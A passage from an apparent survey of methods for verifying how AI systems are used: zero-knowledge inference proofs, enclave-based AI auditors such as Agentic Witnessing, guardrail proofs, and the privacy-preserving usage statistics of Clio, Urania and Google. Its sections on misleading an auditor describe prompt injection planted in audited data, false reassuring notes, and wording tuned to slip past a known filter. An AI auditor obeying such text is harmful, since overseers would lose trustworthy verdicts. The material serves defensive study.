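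Progress on inference has been fast. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proved a run of the small model GPT-2 in under 25 seconds, at least 185 times faster than the earlier systems in its comparison. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) handled Meta's much larger Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, but took 44 minutes to prove a run on a single token, using a server with 4 terabytes of memory. That server could run the model normally in well under a second, so the proof took many thousands of times as long as the computation.

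Proving a full answer looked impractical. *DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate that zkLLM, a prover from 2024, would need 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model, plus another 23 days to compute commitments. The 23-day figure is probably too high, because a company can commit to its weights once and reuse the commitment.

Newer provers also avoid repeating the work for every token. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that certifies the finished output as a whole. The system proves 86 tokens a minute for Gemma 3, one of Google's open models, so a 300-token answer would take about three and a half minutes. Spreading the work over several machines raised the system's best speed to 1,855 tokens a minute. Several of the authors work for Lagrange Labs, which helped develop the system.

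noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports a much stronger result from a company called Attestable. In August 2026 it announced early results for Gemma 4 31B, a model with 31 billion parameters, of 53 tokens a second on a single NVIDIA H100 chip. If that is the proving speed, a 16,000-token conversation would take about five minutes. An H100 can ordinarily process text with a model of this size at thousands of tokens a second, so the proof would still cost roughly a hundred times as much as the computation. But Attestable did not name its proof system or publish the total proving time or the memory required, so outsiders have little to check.

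Liang and colleagues designed a proof specifically for audits. The auditor chooses the type of test, the company commits to its model, and then the auditor chooses the test texts, so the company can't tune the model to them. The company proves the model's score on those texts, such as how well it predicts them or how strongly it leans towards refusing harmful requests. For a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens, they estimate that proving takes 131 seconds, about a thousand times as long as an ordinary run. They timed the separate operations on made-up numbers and added up the results, so a complete proof might take longer.

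| Source | Model and workload | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, one token | 44 minutes | 23 MB | 100 seconds |
| Gailly and colleagues | Gemma 3, whole answers | 0.7 seconds per token | not stated | 1 to 3.7 seconds |
| noze, on Attestable | Gemma 4 31B, up to 16,000 tokens | 53 tokens a second, if this is proving speed | 4 to 8 MB | 0.2 to 0.6 seconds |
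| Liang and colleagues | 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, 512 tokens | 41 to 59 seconds, summed from parts | 18 to 21 MB | under 0.5 seconds |

The checking times span each system's various tests. The systems were tested on different hardware, so the table does not rank them fairly, but together the results suggest that overheads have fallen a long way since 2024. None of these systems has proved a run of a frontier model. One necessary step, committing to the weights, seems feasible at that scale. Liang and colleagues needed a little over two minutes per billion parameters, so a trillion-parameter model would take about a day and a half on one chip like theirs, and the company would need to do this only once per model. Proofs can also run in parallel. *NanoZK* (2026) gives each layer of the model its own small proof, so a company with enough machines waits only for the slowest layer. Ansari's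 estimate of five to ten years of research may therefore be too pessimistic for audits that check a few chosen answers. The estimate looks more reasonable for proving everything a popular chatbot writes, because even a hundredfold overhead would multiply the company's computing bill by a hundred.

Faster methods give up part of the guarantee. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM at 388 seconds for a run of Llama-2-7B, while its own method commits to a run in about 6 milliseconds and then opens a small part of the computation for inspection. But each inspection reveals some of the model's weights, which the company wants to hide. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) uses secure multi-party computation and is about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method on the same model. This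 method needs several parties that do not collude, which may be difficult to arrange if one company or government controls all the computers.

### When a full proof is worth the price

Scaramuzza and colleagues propose ZKMLOps, a software engineering framework that organises an audit around whichever proof system suits it. The company's technical staff first write a document recording the audit's purpose, the stage of the model's lifecycle it covers, the proof system they chose and the drawbacks of that choice. Software then takes the audit through setup, the exchange of keys, proof and verification, and checks at each step that the right files exist.

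In one worked example, a bank must show an auditor that its credit scores come from an approved model. The bank commits to everything that defines the computation, including the rounded weights and the lookup tables, so any later change invalidates the old proofs. It must also show that each input is on a list approved by the regulator. The auditor receives the proof, the verification key and the commitments, but never sees the model.

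For a model with 110 parameters, a proof took about 0.6 seconds, over 100,000 times longer than the 4.7 microseconds needed for the plain calculation. The ratio was similar for a model with 7,800 parameters. Scaramuzza and colleagues also tested five image models with between 0.4 and 3.5 million parameters, and each proof took just under 8 seconds. The times were nearly the same because the software padded all five computations to the same size, so they do not show that proofs for larger models would be as fast.

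Given this overhead, Scaramuzza and colleagues recommend full proofs for "audit-on-demand", in which an auditor wants to verify a single output, was not present when the company produced the proof, may want to check it again months later, and does not want to trust a chip maker. In a court case, for example, a judge might want to know whether the risk score used to deny a defendant bail came from the approved model, and could wait an hour for the answer.

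They prefer enclaves when the auditor is willing to trust the hardware. In the studies they cite, enclaves at most roughly doubled the running time. They recommend random sampling for a continuous stream of requests. The company proves perhaps one request in a thousand and adds the rest to a chain of hashes. This cut the average overhead about 400-fold for the 110-parameter model. But the test stream had only 300 requests, so sampling one in a thousand would often have produced no proofs.

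Sampling is good at catching a company that routinely substitutes a cheaper model, but much worse at catching rare abuse. If a company used an unapproved model for twenty requests, a random check of one request in a thousand would have about a 2% chance of including any of them.

### When the claim depends on judgement

All these proofs concern calculations that a computer can do unaided. Claims about the meaning of a request often need outside judgement, such as a lawyer's opinion on whether the request was proper. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) ask in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* whether zero-knowledge proofs can cover such claims too. In one of their examples, an AI system reads an employee's medical records and concludes that the employee is fit to work at heights. The employer wants assurance that a physician would agree, but should not see the records.

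In their model, a prover holds secret data w, here the medical records, and makes a public claim x. A fixed checking procedure D takes both as input and can query an oracle f, which stands for any source D can consult but cannot compute, such as a physician or a laboratory test. The prover claims to have a w that makes D accept, written D^f(x, w) = 1. The verifier knows x and can also query the oracle, but does not have w.

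Short proofs that are quick to check are hard to produce when a claim depends on judgement, even if nothing has to be kept secret. Checking an ordinary zero-knowledge proof can be much faster than rerunning the computation it covers, but Chiesa and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that no method can achieve this for every claim that depends on an oracle. Researchers have got round the theorem only by adding assumptions. One approach, called debate, assumes that a second, honest AI argues against the first. Another assumes that a few wrong answers from the oracle would not change the conclusion, so the verifier can spot-check. Chiesa and colleagues therefore require only that the proof preserve privacy, and not that it be quick to check.

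Their first theorem shows that privacy is impossible in general, even if the verifier may take longer than the original computation. The proof uses a table of random zeros and ones that can be read only by querying the oracle. The table has m columns and 2^m rows, one for each possible m-bit secret. The claim is that some row contains only zeros, and the secret is that row's label. Anyone who knows the label can check the claim with m queries, but finding the row by guessing is infeasible.

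Suppose that no row is all zeros, which is true of about 37% of such tables. A cheat picks a row at random, pretends that its entries are all zeros, and otherwise does what an honest prover would do. The cheat's messages are the same as those an honest prover would send if that row were all zeros. The verifier must accept the honest prover and reject the cheat, but the two cases differ only in that row. So the verifier must query the oracle about the row, and to do that it must know the row's label, which is the secret. The same argument applies to debate when only one side knows the secret. If both sides know it, a dishonest one can tell the verifier.

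The theorem uses an artificial example, in which the oracle's answers are random, to show that no method works for every claim. Private checks of particular claims may still be possible. In practice, however, a regulator who wants to confirm what a lawyer thought of a minister's prompt has to ask the lawyer about it, and so must know what the prompt says.

Chiesa and colleagues' second theorem solves this problem by having the oracle sign its answers. The physician answers the questions about the records and digitally signs each question and answer. The prover keeps these signed answers secret and proves in zero knowledge that they are genuine and make D accept. Checking a signature is an ordinary calculation, so the verifier no longer needs to question the physician, and the proof is again quick to check.

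The signer still sees every question, and everyone has to trust the signer to sign only honest answers and to protect the signing key. This brings back the recursive oversight problem in a milder form. Suppose a retired judge read a ministry's prompts and signed a ruling on each. The ministry could then prove to parliament that every prompt in its committed log had a ruling of "proper", without showing parliament any of the prompts. The log could also be split among several judges so that no judge saw all of it.

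### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof applies to the committed model, which may not be the one in use. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the deployment integrity gap, citing Volkswagen's programming of its cars to behave differently during emissions tests. They suggest closing the gap with an enclave that attests to the running software, or with a chain of hashes covering every input and output, but both bring back the problem of who owns the machine. For a public chatbot, outsiders such as journalists could save the answers they receive and later demand proofs for a random selection. Substituting another model would then be risky because the company could not predict which answers it would have to prove. This would not work for an internal model used only by executives, since outsiders would have no answers to check.

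The inputs may also be false. The bank's regulator can approve a list of test inputs in advance, and Liang and colleagues let the auditor choose the test texts. Unlike the double-blind evaluations, their method shows the texts to the company, so the auditor should not reuse them. False usage records are harder to prevent because the company writes the records itself and can invent ones that pass every check, as it can with an enclave.

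Finally, the proved property may not be the one that matters. Liang and colleagues warn against reading their certificates as broader guarantees about a model's safety. A company might prove that its chatbot's system prompt never contains the phrase "vote for", even though the prompt tells the chatbot to bring up the incumbent's achievements whenever a user mentions taxes. The constraints can also contain mistakes. If the bank left out the fourth constraint in the neuron example, it could give any applicant a score of zero and the proof would still pass. An overseer therefore needs someone who can read the constraints and judge whether they match the company's claim.

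## An AI auditor that answers yes-or-no questions about private records

Suppose a ministry claims that none of its staff have asked an AI system to monitor the government's critics. A zero-knowledge proof could show that the usage records never contain the word "critic", but staff could still have asked for a list of everyone who complained online about the minister. Someone has to read the requests to check the claim, but the ministry does not want an outsider to do so.

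A language model could read the records instead. It could run in a secure enclave, answer an overseer's questions about the requests, and keep nothing once the enclave shuts down, whereas a human inspector cannot forget the records on demand. In *Agentic Witnessing*, Rowstron (2026) sets out a detailed protocol for such an auditor and tests a prototype. Rowstron works at ARIA, a British government agency that funds research.

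### How Agentic Witnessing works

The protocol has three software agents. The prover holds the private data, and the verifier asks questions to check a claim about that data. The auditor, a language model with some supporting code in an enclave, reads the data and answers the questions. In the example, the ministry would run the prover and a parliamentary committee would run the verifier.

The prover first hashes every file and gives the auditor a signed list of the hashes. If the prover later changes a file, its hash no longer matches the list and the auditor stops. The prover also sets how many questions the verifier may ask (40 in Rowstron's example) and how many times the auditor may consult the data for each question (50). Both sides check the enclave's attestation to confirm that it is running the published auditor program.

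The verifier then sends a question straight to the auditor, such as "Does any request seek information about people who criticised the minister?" To answer it, the auditor can list the prover's files, read one of them, or search them all. It can reply only with true, false, unsure or error, and gives no explanation. An ordinary program enforces this limit, so a verifier who tricks the auditor into quoting a file still doesn't receive the quotation. The verifier's own language model uses each answer to choose the next question, and eventually writes a verdict.

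Meanwhile, the prover and the auditor keep a joint record. If qᵢ is the auditor's i-th lookup and aᵢ is the result, both compute

Hᵢ = Hash(Hᵢ₋₁, qᵢ, aᵢ)

and sign the chain as it grows. Each hash depends on all the earlier ones, so nobody can alter an old entry without changing every hash after it. The verifier gets a signed certificate for each answer. Both sides also get an encrypted copy of the full log, including the auditor's reasoning, but only the prover has the key. The prover could open the log in court to show how the auditor reached a conclusion.

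### What forty answers can reveal

A series of n yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2ⁿ possibilities, so it reveals at most n bits. Twenty questions can single out one of 1,048,576 possibilities, and 33 can single out one person among everyone alive. A verifier trying to steal a password would ask whether its first character comes before "m" in the alphabet, then keep halving the remaining options.

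Rowstron's four possible answers raise the maximum to log₂ 4 = 2 bits per question, or 80 bits for 40 questions, which is far too little to reconstruct a model's weights or a 256-bit encryption key. But this limit covers only one session, and four sessions could reveal up to 320 bits, more than the whole key. The prover would therefore have to count questions across sessions and across any verifiers who might pool their answers.

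The limit also doesn't restrict what the bits reveal. Ten answers could identify which of a thousand officials sent a particular request, and a single answer could reveal that a head of government had asked about the symptoms of a serious illness. The parties therefore need to agree on which questions are acceptable. Rowstron suggests that the prover could approve each question beforehand, but this would give a guilty prover a veto, as with PySyft. In *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, both parties sign a plan in advance, and the enclave evaluates only questions within it. Disputes about scope then happen before the audit, when a refusal reveals less but is also less likely to have consequences.

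A question budget also constrains honest overseers. Rowstron's verifier needed 38 questions on average to check five properties of a codebase. Broad questions make the best use of the budget, because "did any request do this?" counts as one question whether the log holds ten requests or ten million. But the auditor can't read ten million requests in 50 lookups, so it has to rely on the search function, which the prover runs. Rowstron notes that the auditor can detect a rigged search if it later opens a file that the search should have returned. If a ministry left one improper request out of the search results, though, the auditor would probably never open that request.

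### Tests on 21 codebases

Rowstron tested the system on computer code, not usage records. The task imitated a check in scientific publishing, where reviewers examine whether a paper's code matches the paper. Rowstron treated the public code from 21 papers as private. The verifier checked whether the code implemented the paper, had produced the paper's results, was complete and tested, and was of production or prototype quality. It also checked whether the code's cryptography was correct.

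Each audit took between 20 and 85 minutes, and calls to the language model accounted for at least 96% of that time. Rowstron does not report what those calls cost.

The results on the first two questions look good. Of the 42 answers, 37 were "yes", as one would expect for published work, and Rowstron judged the other five correct. For example, one codebase lacked the changes to Linux that its paper described. Rowstron then gave the verifier a randomly chosen wrong paper for each codebase, and all 42 answers were "no".

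The other three questions did not mention the paper, so swapping it should have made no difference, but 18 of the 63 answers (29%) changed. Rowstron puts the share at less than 20%, which is right only if the total includes the first two questions. On the cryptography question, 8 of the 21 answers changed, including five that switched between "yes" and "no". Rowstron thinks these were mostly borderline cases. Even so, an official whose career depended on the answer would have good reason to demand a second run.

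Rowstron also gave the code to Gemini CLI, Google's coding assistant, which disagreed with 11 of the 105 verdicts. In one codebase, StreamBox, it found only empty skeletons of source files. The original system had correctly concluded that StreamBox did not implement its paper, but also that the code was complete and tested. The system could give such contradictory answers because it retains nothing between questions. Agreement between the two tools is only weak evidence of accuracy, because both used the same Google model and nobody checked every answer by hand.

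The experiments did not test the hardware security, because Rowstron emulated the enclave and its attestation on an ordinary processor. The auditor sent what it read over the internet to Gemini 3 Pro Preview, so a ministry using this version would hide its requests from the committee but not from Google. Rowstron also describes a version that runs a small open model inside the enclave, but the tests focus on the version that uses Gemini.

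Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, ran small open models (7 to 9 billion parameters) in a real enclave. Their system answers in free text, and they found that private details could still leak through the answers. They retrained the models to resist this and added other models to check and reword the output. Rowstron's design avoids most of this problem by allowing only four fixed answers.

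### Hiding the judge, or certifying the filter

Rowstron publishes the auditor's code and hides the data, whereas *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) hides the model and scoring criteria. A public agency uses a language model to help score grant applications, and keeps the model and criteria secret so that applicants can't tailor their applications to them. A rejected applicant may still want to confirm that the agency applied the approved model and criteria to the application as submitted.

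In Bicakci's design, the agency publishes a signed list of hashes for the approved model, criteria and prompt. For each application, the enclave produces a signed and dated bundle containing the score report and hashes of the original file, the cleaned-up text, the model and the criteria. An appeals board can compare the bundle's hashes with the published list without seeing the criteria.

Bicakci reports no experiments and claims only that the bundle shows which process ran, not that the scores were fair. Bicakci also sees a conflict of interest if the agency maintains the list of approved hashes, and would prefer that an independent body hold it. The bundle leaves the enclave before it enters the audit log, so an agency might also score an application twice and log only the result it preferred.

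*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) addresses a narrower claim, that an AI agent's answer passed through a particular safety filter. The developer runs an open-source filter in an enclave and loads the private agent behind it, so that every message to or from the agent goes through the filter. The enclave then signs a statement that ties the answer to the filter's hash. On an Amazon enclave, generating and filtering answers took 25% to 38% longer than usual. The machine cost about 18 times as much as a basic one, but only 19 cents an hour. Verification caught all 210 simulated attempts to tamper with the filter, the signed statement or the answer.

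But Llama Guard 3, one of the filters Jin and colleagues used, caught only 54% of the unsafe content in their test. They also warn that a dishonest developer can study the open-source filter, find wording that gets past it, and keep misleading users while showing them a valid proof. Their example is a financial news agent that passes off false advice this way, and they say that nobody should advertise the technique as proof of safety. Similarly, a ministry could prove that it ran a filter against surveillance requests while its staff used phrasing they had already tested on their own copy of it.

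### How an audited party could mislead the auditor

In Rowstron's system, attestation likewise shows which auditor ran, but not whether it judged well. The audited party also wrote much of what the auditor reads, so it has several ways to influence the answer.

The crudest attack is prompt injection, in which the data contains instructions to the auditor, such as a line in a file telling it to report no violations. Rowstron accepts that an auditor has to read such text, and relies on deterrence. The prover has to plant the text before the audit begins, because files changed later wouldn't match their hashes, and the signed record then preserves the evidence. The verifier can also ask whether the data contains any such instructions, although the auditor answering that question may already be following them. A more serious weakness is that only the prover can decrypt the log. A court would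 have to order the prover to open it, and the verifier would first need some reason to suspect cheating.

A subtler approach is to add reassuring statements to the records. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave AI code reviewers pairs of functions, one with a real security flaw and one with the flaw fixed, along with notes supposedly from an analysis program. False notes that a safeguard was present lowered detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False notes that a safeguard was missing never significantly lowered accuracy and often raised it, because the models checked for the safeguard and found it. If reassurances in usage records mislead AI auditors in the same way, a ministry could make a request to profile journalists look acceptable by adding "approved by the legal department for a security exercise".

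Even without deception, some models are too lenient. For *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to rate how well 120 fictional AI systems complied with the EU's AI Act, and compared the ratings with those of legal experts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the median expert on a five-point scale in all but seven cases. But o3 mini gave a higher rating than the median expert in 54% of cases and a lower one in under 2%. Newer models may well do better. However, the experts agreed only moderately, and gave one document scores of 1, 5 and 5, so some claims may have no settled answer.

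### Proposed remedies

Telling a model to be sceptical does not reliably fix the problem. Liu and Gao's best instruction, which told the model to treat assurances as claims to verify, failed when they repeated the test on new code. Checking each note against the code in a separate step, then showing the model which notes were false, worked better. When the notes were false assurances, this raised one model's accuracy by 12 points, but a second model's gain was half as large and not statistically significant. This remedy also requires evidence to check the notes against. An auditor can look for a safeguard in the code, but it cannot tell from a usage record whether the legal department really approved a request.

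Bicakci would strip hidden text, invisible characters and metadata from documents before the model reads them, and record anything suspicious. Neutral file names would probably help too, since *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) found that an AI judge's assessment of a text shifts slightly with its file name. But this cleaning can't remove lies in a document's visible text.

Another option is to use several models. *Auditor-in-a-Box*, a blog post about a prototype that runs an open model in a real enclave, suggests approving several models and picking one at random for each audit, so that an injection would have to work on all of them. A reader commenting on the post proposes a majority vote among five models from five countries. A vote would help less against mistakes the models share, and *Chain-of-Models* (2026) warns that panels of AI judges can have the same blind spots.

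Open models also let the audited party practise on an identical copy until it finds an injection that works. A secret model would prevent this, but the audited party might not trust it with the data. Open models do have the advantage that anyone can measure the error rate of the exact auditor that the attestation identifies. As a compromise, *Auditor-in-a-Box* suggests that each side add its own secret filter to detect injections. Each filter would have read-only access and could output only a few bits.

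If an auditor wrongly flags one innocent request in a thousand, it will flag about a thousand in a log of a million, and will always answer "yes" to "did any request do this?", even if none did. To address such false alarms, *Auditor-in-a-Box* includes an appeals process. The accused party can correct an error in the data or propose another question whose answer would clear it, and the enclave evaluates the appeal. A public ledger records both successful and rejected appeals, so repeated attempts to get past the auditor would be visible. Allowing corrections to usage records seems risky, because the accused party could use them to edit the evidence. Appeals also don't help detect violations that the auditor misses.

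The AI auditor can still check only the data it receives. In the same comment, the reader objects that parties could easily tamper with data they submit themselves, and suggests connecting the enclave directly to the data centre. *Auditor-in-a-Box* proposes that a human auditor with access to the company's systems choose the questions and set up the checks. That person would return periodically to confirm that the checks still run on the company's live systems and to look for new questions to ask.

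## Statistics on AI use: Clio, Urania and Google's private insights

Rowstron's auditor reads the records of one organisation. An overseer may instead want to know how a whole population uses an AI system, for example how often people ask a chatbot to write election propaganda. The company running the chatbot has the answer in millions of private conversations. Language models can now read and sort those conversations, so the company can publish totals without its staff reading what users wrote. Anthropic and Google have both built such systems, but they protect privacy differently, and outsiders can check much more of Google's system.

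### Clio

Anthropic built Clio to learn what people do with its Claude models (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A small Claude model reads each conversation and answers a fixed question about it, such as what task the user wanted done, leaving out private details. Software then converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups answers with similar numbers into clusters. Clio drops any cluster with too few accounts or conversations. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a title and summary, again without private details. Finally, a model removes any cluster whose summary still contains private details. A run over 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

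To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct topic out of 20, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy was lower, at 84%, on a second set about harmful topics, which an overseer would care about most.

Anthropic tested Clio's privacy by having a language model grade 5,000 real conversations on a five-point scale. About 10% of the raw conversations contained details that could identify a person or a small group, such as a 15-person business. That share fell to about 1.5% after Clio's first step and to zero in the final cluster summaries.

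Anthropic also uses Clio to find abuse, but with weaker privacy protections. These safety runs skip the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to accounts. One run exposed a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Anthropic promises in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* that Clio never analyses a specific individual's behaviour, but this can be true only of the research runs.

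Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let outsiders design studies with it. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR each studied about 250,000 conversations. The Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning ones that affect others or are hard to undo.

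The outside researchers never saw the conversations, and Anthropic admits that this makes errors hard to catch. If a question is badly worded, conversations can end up in misleading categories, and nobody can read the originals to check. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the company removed one question from Oxford's results because it suspected this had happened. The appendix also warns that Claude will find a problem in every conversation if the question is worded to require one, and that cluster sizes can't support strong claims about how common a harm is. To measure the rate of misuse, an overseer would do better to fix the categories in advance and include one for "nothing notable".

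### Attacks on Clio-style privacy

Clio's privacy protection depends on several language models each leaving out private details. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (*CLIOPATRA*, 2026) tested whether an attacker could get past all of them at once. They ran their own copy of Clio on 1,000 real conversations from a public dataset, plus an invented medical conversation. The attacker knew the invented patient's age, gender and one symptom, could add conversations to the data, and tried to learn the patient's illness from the published summaries.

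The experiment covered 100 patients. Guessing from the known facts alone gave the right illness 22% of the time. With the summaries, the attacker named the right illness 71% of the time when Clio ran on Qwen models and 34% when it ran on Claude models. A more cautious attacker named an illness only when the summaries seemed to reveal it. This attacker named one for 65% of patients with Qwen and 17% with Claude, and was almost always right.

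Larger datasets made the attack much harder. Against Claude models, a cautious attacker who knew five symptoms succeeded for 26% of patients in a dataset of 1,000 conversations, but only 2% in one of 100,000. Annamalai and colleagues also ran Clio's final privacy check on 163 summaries that had revealed an illness, and it flagged none of them.

For its own test, Anthropic had commissioned privacy researchers at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks trying to identify users from the clusters in the 2026 pilot and failed. They linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, so Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially. But the researchers worked from finished clusters. Anthropic considers planted conversations impractical, because an attacker would not know the study's question or dates in advance, and the planted conversations would have to be randomly sampled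 from a huge volume of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the outside researchers, or people they know, could know these details.

Anthropic is probably right that the risk to any one Claude user is small. However, much of that safety comes from Claude's heavy traffic and from keeping the dates secret, and a small company or a single ministry running a similar tool would have less traffic and less secrecy. *CLIOPATRA* has three authors, one of whom works at Google and helped design both of the Google systems below, so the paper is not neutral about the alternatives, but its figures come from a direct test.

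In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) tested a cruder design by planting fake email addresses, phone numbers and other traceable strings in 3,000 synthetic conversations, then publishing summaries that quoted sample text. The planted strings leaked from 50 of the 52 clusters that contained them. Requiring at least 25 conversations per cluster and deleting anything that looked like an identifier eliminated the leaks, but reduced the number of published clusters from 54 to 32.

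Neither result is surprising, because a summary that quotes people will leak what they wrote, and Mehta's deletion rules included patterns that matched the planted strings. But real conversations identify people in ways no pattern would catch, such as by describing their job and town.

### The guarantee of differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what a published result can reveal even if every language model involved does its job badly. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, give the standard definition. A publishing method M satisfies it if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by the addition or removal of one record, and for any set of possible results E,

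Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, so a smaller ε means more privacy. δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for failure, and is zero in the example below. If a "record" is everything one person contributed, the guarantee is user-level.

Suppose a company wants to publish how many users asked its chatbot to unmask an anonymous critic. A reader knows of 39 who did and suspects a senior official was the 40th. The company uses ε = 1 and adds a random whole number k to the true count. It chooses each k with probability 0.462 × e^(−|k|), so zero is the most likely value and values far from zero are rare.

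| Published count | Chance if the official did not ask (true count 39) | Chance if the official asked (true count 40) |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 17.0% | 6.3% |
| 39 | 46.2% | 17.0% |
| 40 | 17.0% | 46.2% |
| 41 | 6.3% | 17.0% |

In every row, one chance is e times the other, or about 2.7 times. If the reader thought there was a 1% chance that the official had asked, the odds were 1 to 99. A published count of 40 or more raises those odds to 2.7 to 99, a chance of about 2.7%. A count of 39 or less lowers the chance to about 0.4%. The count is still accurate, because the noise changes it by more than three only about 3% of the time.

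### Urania

Google researchers designed Urania to do much the same job as Clio, but with this guarantee. Urania adds noise when it chooses the centres of the clusters and again when it counts the conversations in each one, then drops clusters whose noisy counts are too low. A language model picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and a final model writes each cluster's summary from the most frequent keywords. Knop and Liu (2025) point out in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* that the final model never receives the conversations, so nobody can get it to repeat them.

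The guarantee makes Urania's results much less detailed. Liu and colleagues ran Urania and a version without the guarantee on a public set of chatbot conversations. Urania found 72% of the other version's topics at their loosest privacy setting and 8% at their strictest, where the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300.

Even Urania's strictest setting was loose by the standard of the worked example. Each noisy step uses some privacy, measured by ε, and the steps add up to a total ε of about 17 at the loosest setting and 5 at the strictest. With ε = 5, a result could in principle multiply the odds by 148, turning a 1% suspicion into 60%. Urania's guarantee also covers one conversation at a time, so it protects someone with a hundred conversations much less than someone with one.

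The evidence on the summaries' quality is mixed. Language models acting as judges preferred Urania's summaries to the non-private ones in up to 70% of comparisons, but when they scored the two sets separately, both averaged less than 1.4 out of 5.

Urania offered some protection against the attack on Clio. When Annamalai and colleagues tried the attack on a version of Urania with a very loose ε of 25, running on Claude models, 48% of the illnesses the attacker named were correct, compared with 100% for Clio. At ε = 50 the figure was 65%, and with Qwen models it was 100%. A formal guarantee therefore means little unless the value of ε is known. NIST, which has published guidelines for judging such guarantees, calls differential privacy relatively mature but says that a lack of standards makes it harder to use well.

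### Google's provably private insights

Google already uses its other system to learn what people record with Recorder, an app on its Pixel phones that transcribes recordings. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how the system works.

If a user has agreed to help improve the app, their phone encrypts some of their transcripts and uploads them. Each upload includes an access policy listing the programs that may process it. A key service running in a secure enclave holds the decryption keys and releases them only to listed programs that attestation shows are also running in enclaves. Before uploading, the phone confirms that the key service's software and the policy appear in a public log, so Google can't secretly give one user a different policy from everyone else's.

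Inside an enclave, a language model reads one transcript at a time and assigns it to a category, such as a reminder or a business meeting. The system clears the model's working memory after each transcript. Another program counts the transcripts in each category, adds noise to the totals and releases only the noisy totals to Google. The key service records which uploads the system has already counted, so Google cannot average out the noise by running the same data through repeatedly.

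The model is Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 4 billion parameters. The published figures use ε = 1. Tandon reports in *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* that Google's production workloads run entirely on ordinary processors, in batches of up to about 100,000 inputs. Speed and memory limits make it hard to use models with more than 20 billion parameters, so Google plans to add AI chips with enclave protection. A small model can tell a reminder from a business meeting, but judging whether a request was an abuse of power would probably require a much more capable one.

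There is some doubt about whether the guarantee covers each user or each upload. Lagzdin and Ramage call it user-level, but the technical paper, *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025), says that the system treats each upload as a separate unit. The two are equivalent only if each phone uploads once in the period covered. The paper says that a per-user guarantee requires careful scheduling of uploads, and describes plans to remove this requirement.

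The system also has the weaknesses of enclaves, and Cheu and colleagues concede that it does not yet protect against leaks through program timing or memory access patterns. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes Google's next design, which adds a second layer of protection. Phones encrypt their data so that a server can add up the encrypted values, and a committee of other phones helps decrypt only the noisy total. No server ever decrypts an individual's data, even inside an enclave. A language model on a server therefore cannot read transcripts, so the method suits numbers that the phone has already computed.

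### Why these statistics cannot expose one person

Lagzdin and Ramage present it as a strength that even a question written to single out one user would reveal nothing about that user. The same protection would limit an overseer asking whether a particular minister had misused a chatbot. With user-level privacy at ε = 1, no published count of misusers can multiply the odds that the minister is a misuser by more than about 2.7, however the overseer words the question. The worked example also assumed that the overseer knew what everyone else had done. A real overseer would not know this and so would learn even less.

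The limit is higher for a full table of categories, because a minister who did not misuse the chatbot would be counted in a different row. Changing the minister's behaviour then alters two rows and can shift the odds by a factor of up to e², or about 7.4. That would raise a 1% suspicion to about 7%, which is still far too low to justify an accusation. The statistics also cannot clear an innocent minister, because the same limit applies to how far they can lower suspicion.

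Publishing more often loosens the limit. Twelve monthly counts at ε = 1 add up to ε = 12, which permits a shift of more than 100,000-fold in the worst case. An overseer could in theory use this to detect someone who misused the system every month, but every other user's privacy would be weakened in the same way. A company that took privacy seriously would stop publishing or add more noise.

Clio has a similar blind spot, though it comes from a rule rather than a theorem. The research runs discard any cluster with too few accounts, so one person's unusual requests either disappear or merge into a broader category. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and can't prove that a behaviour is absent. Their published results also leave out business customers, which would probably include a ministry or large company.

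AI agents make this problem worse because one person can now direct a lot of work. Suppose an executive uses a single account to send 10,000 requests for profiles of journalists. A user-level count would rise by only one, and the noise would hide the increase. Urania protects each conversation separately, so it might show the requests as a new cluster. Its weaker privacy would help an overseer in this case.

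Statistics are much better at revealing misuse that involves many people. If the minister ordered 500 officials to write smears with a public chatbot, the count would rise by about 500, too large a rise for noise of two or three to hide. The overseer would still have to find out who gave the order. To identify a particular account, a company must turn off the protections, as Anthropic does in its safety runs, or use a separate system of alerts.

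### What an outsider can verify

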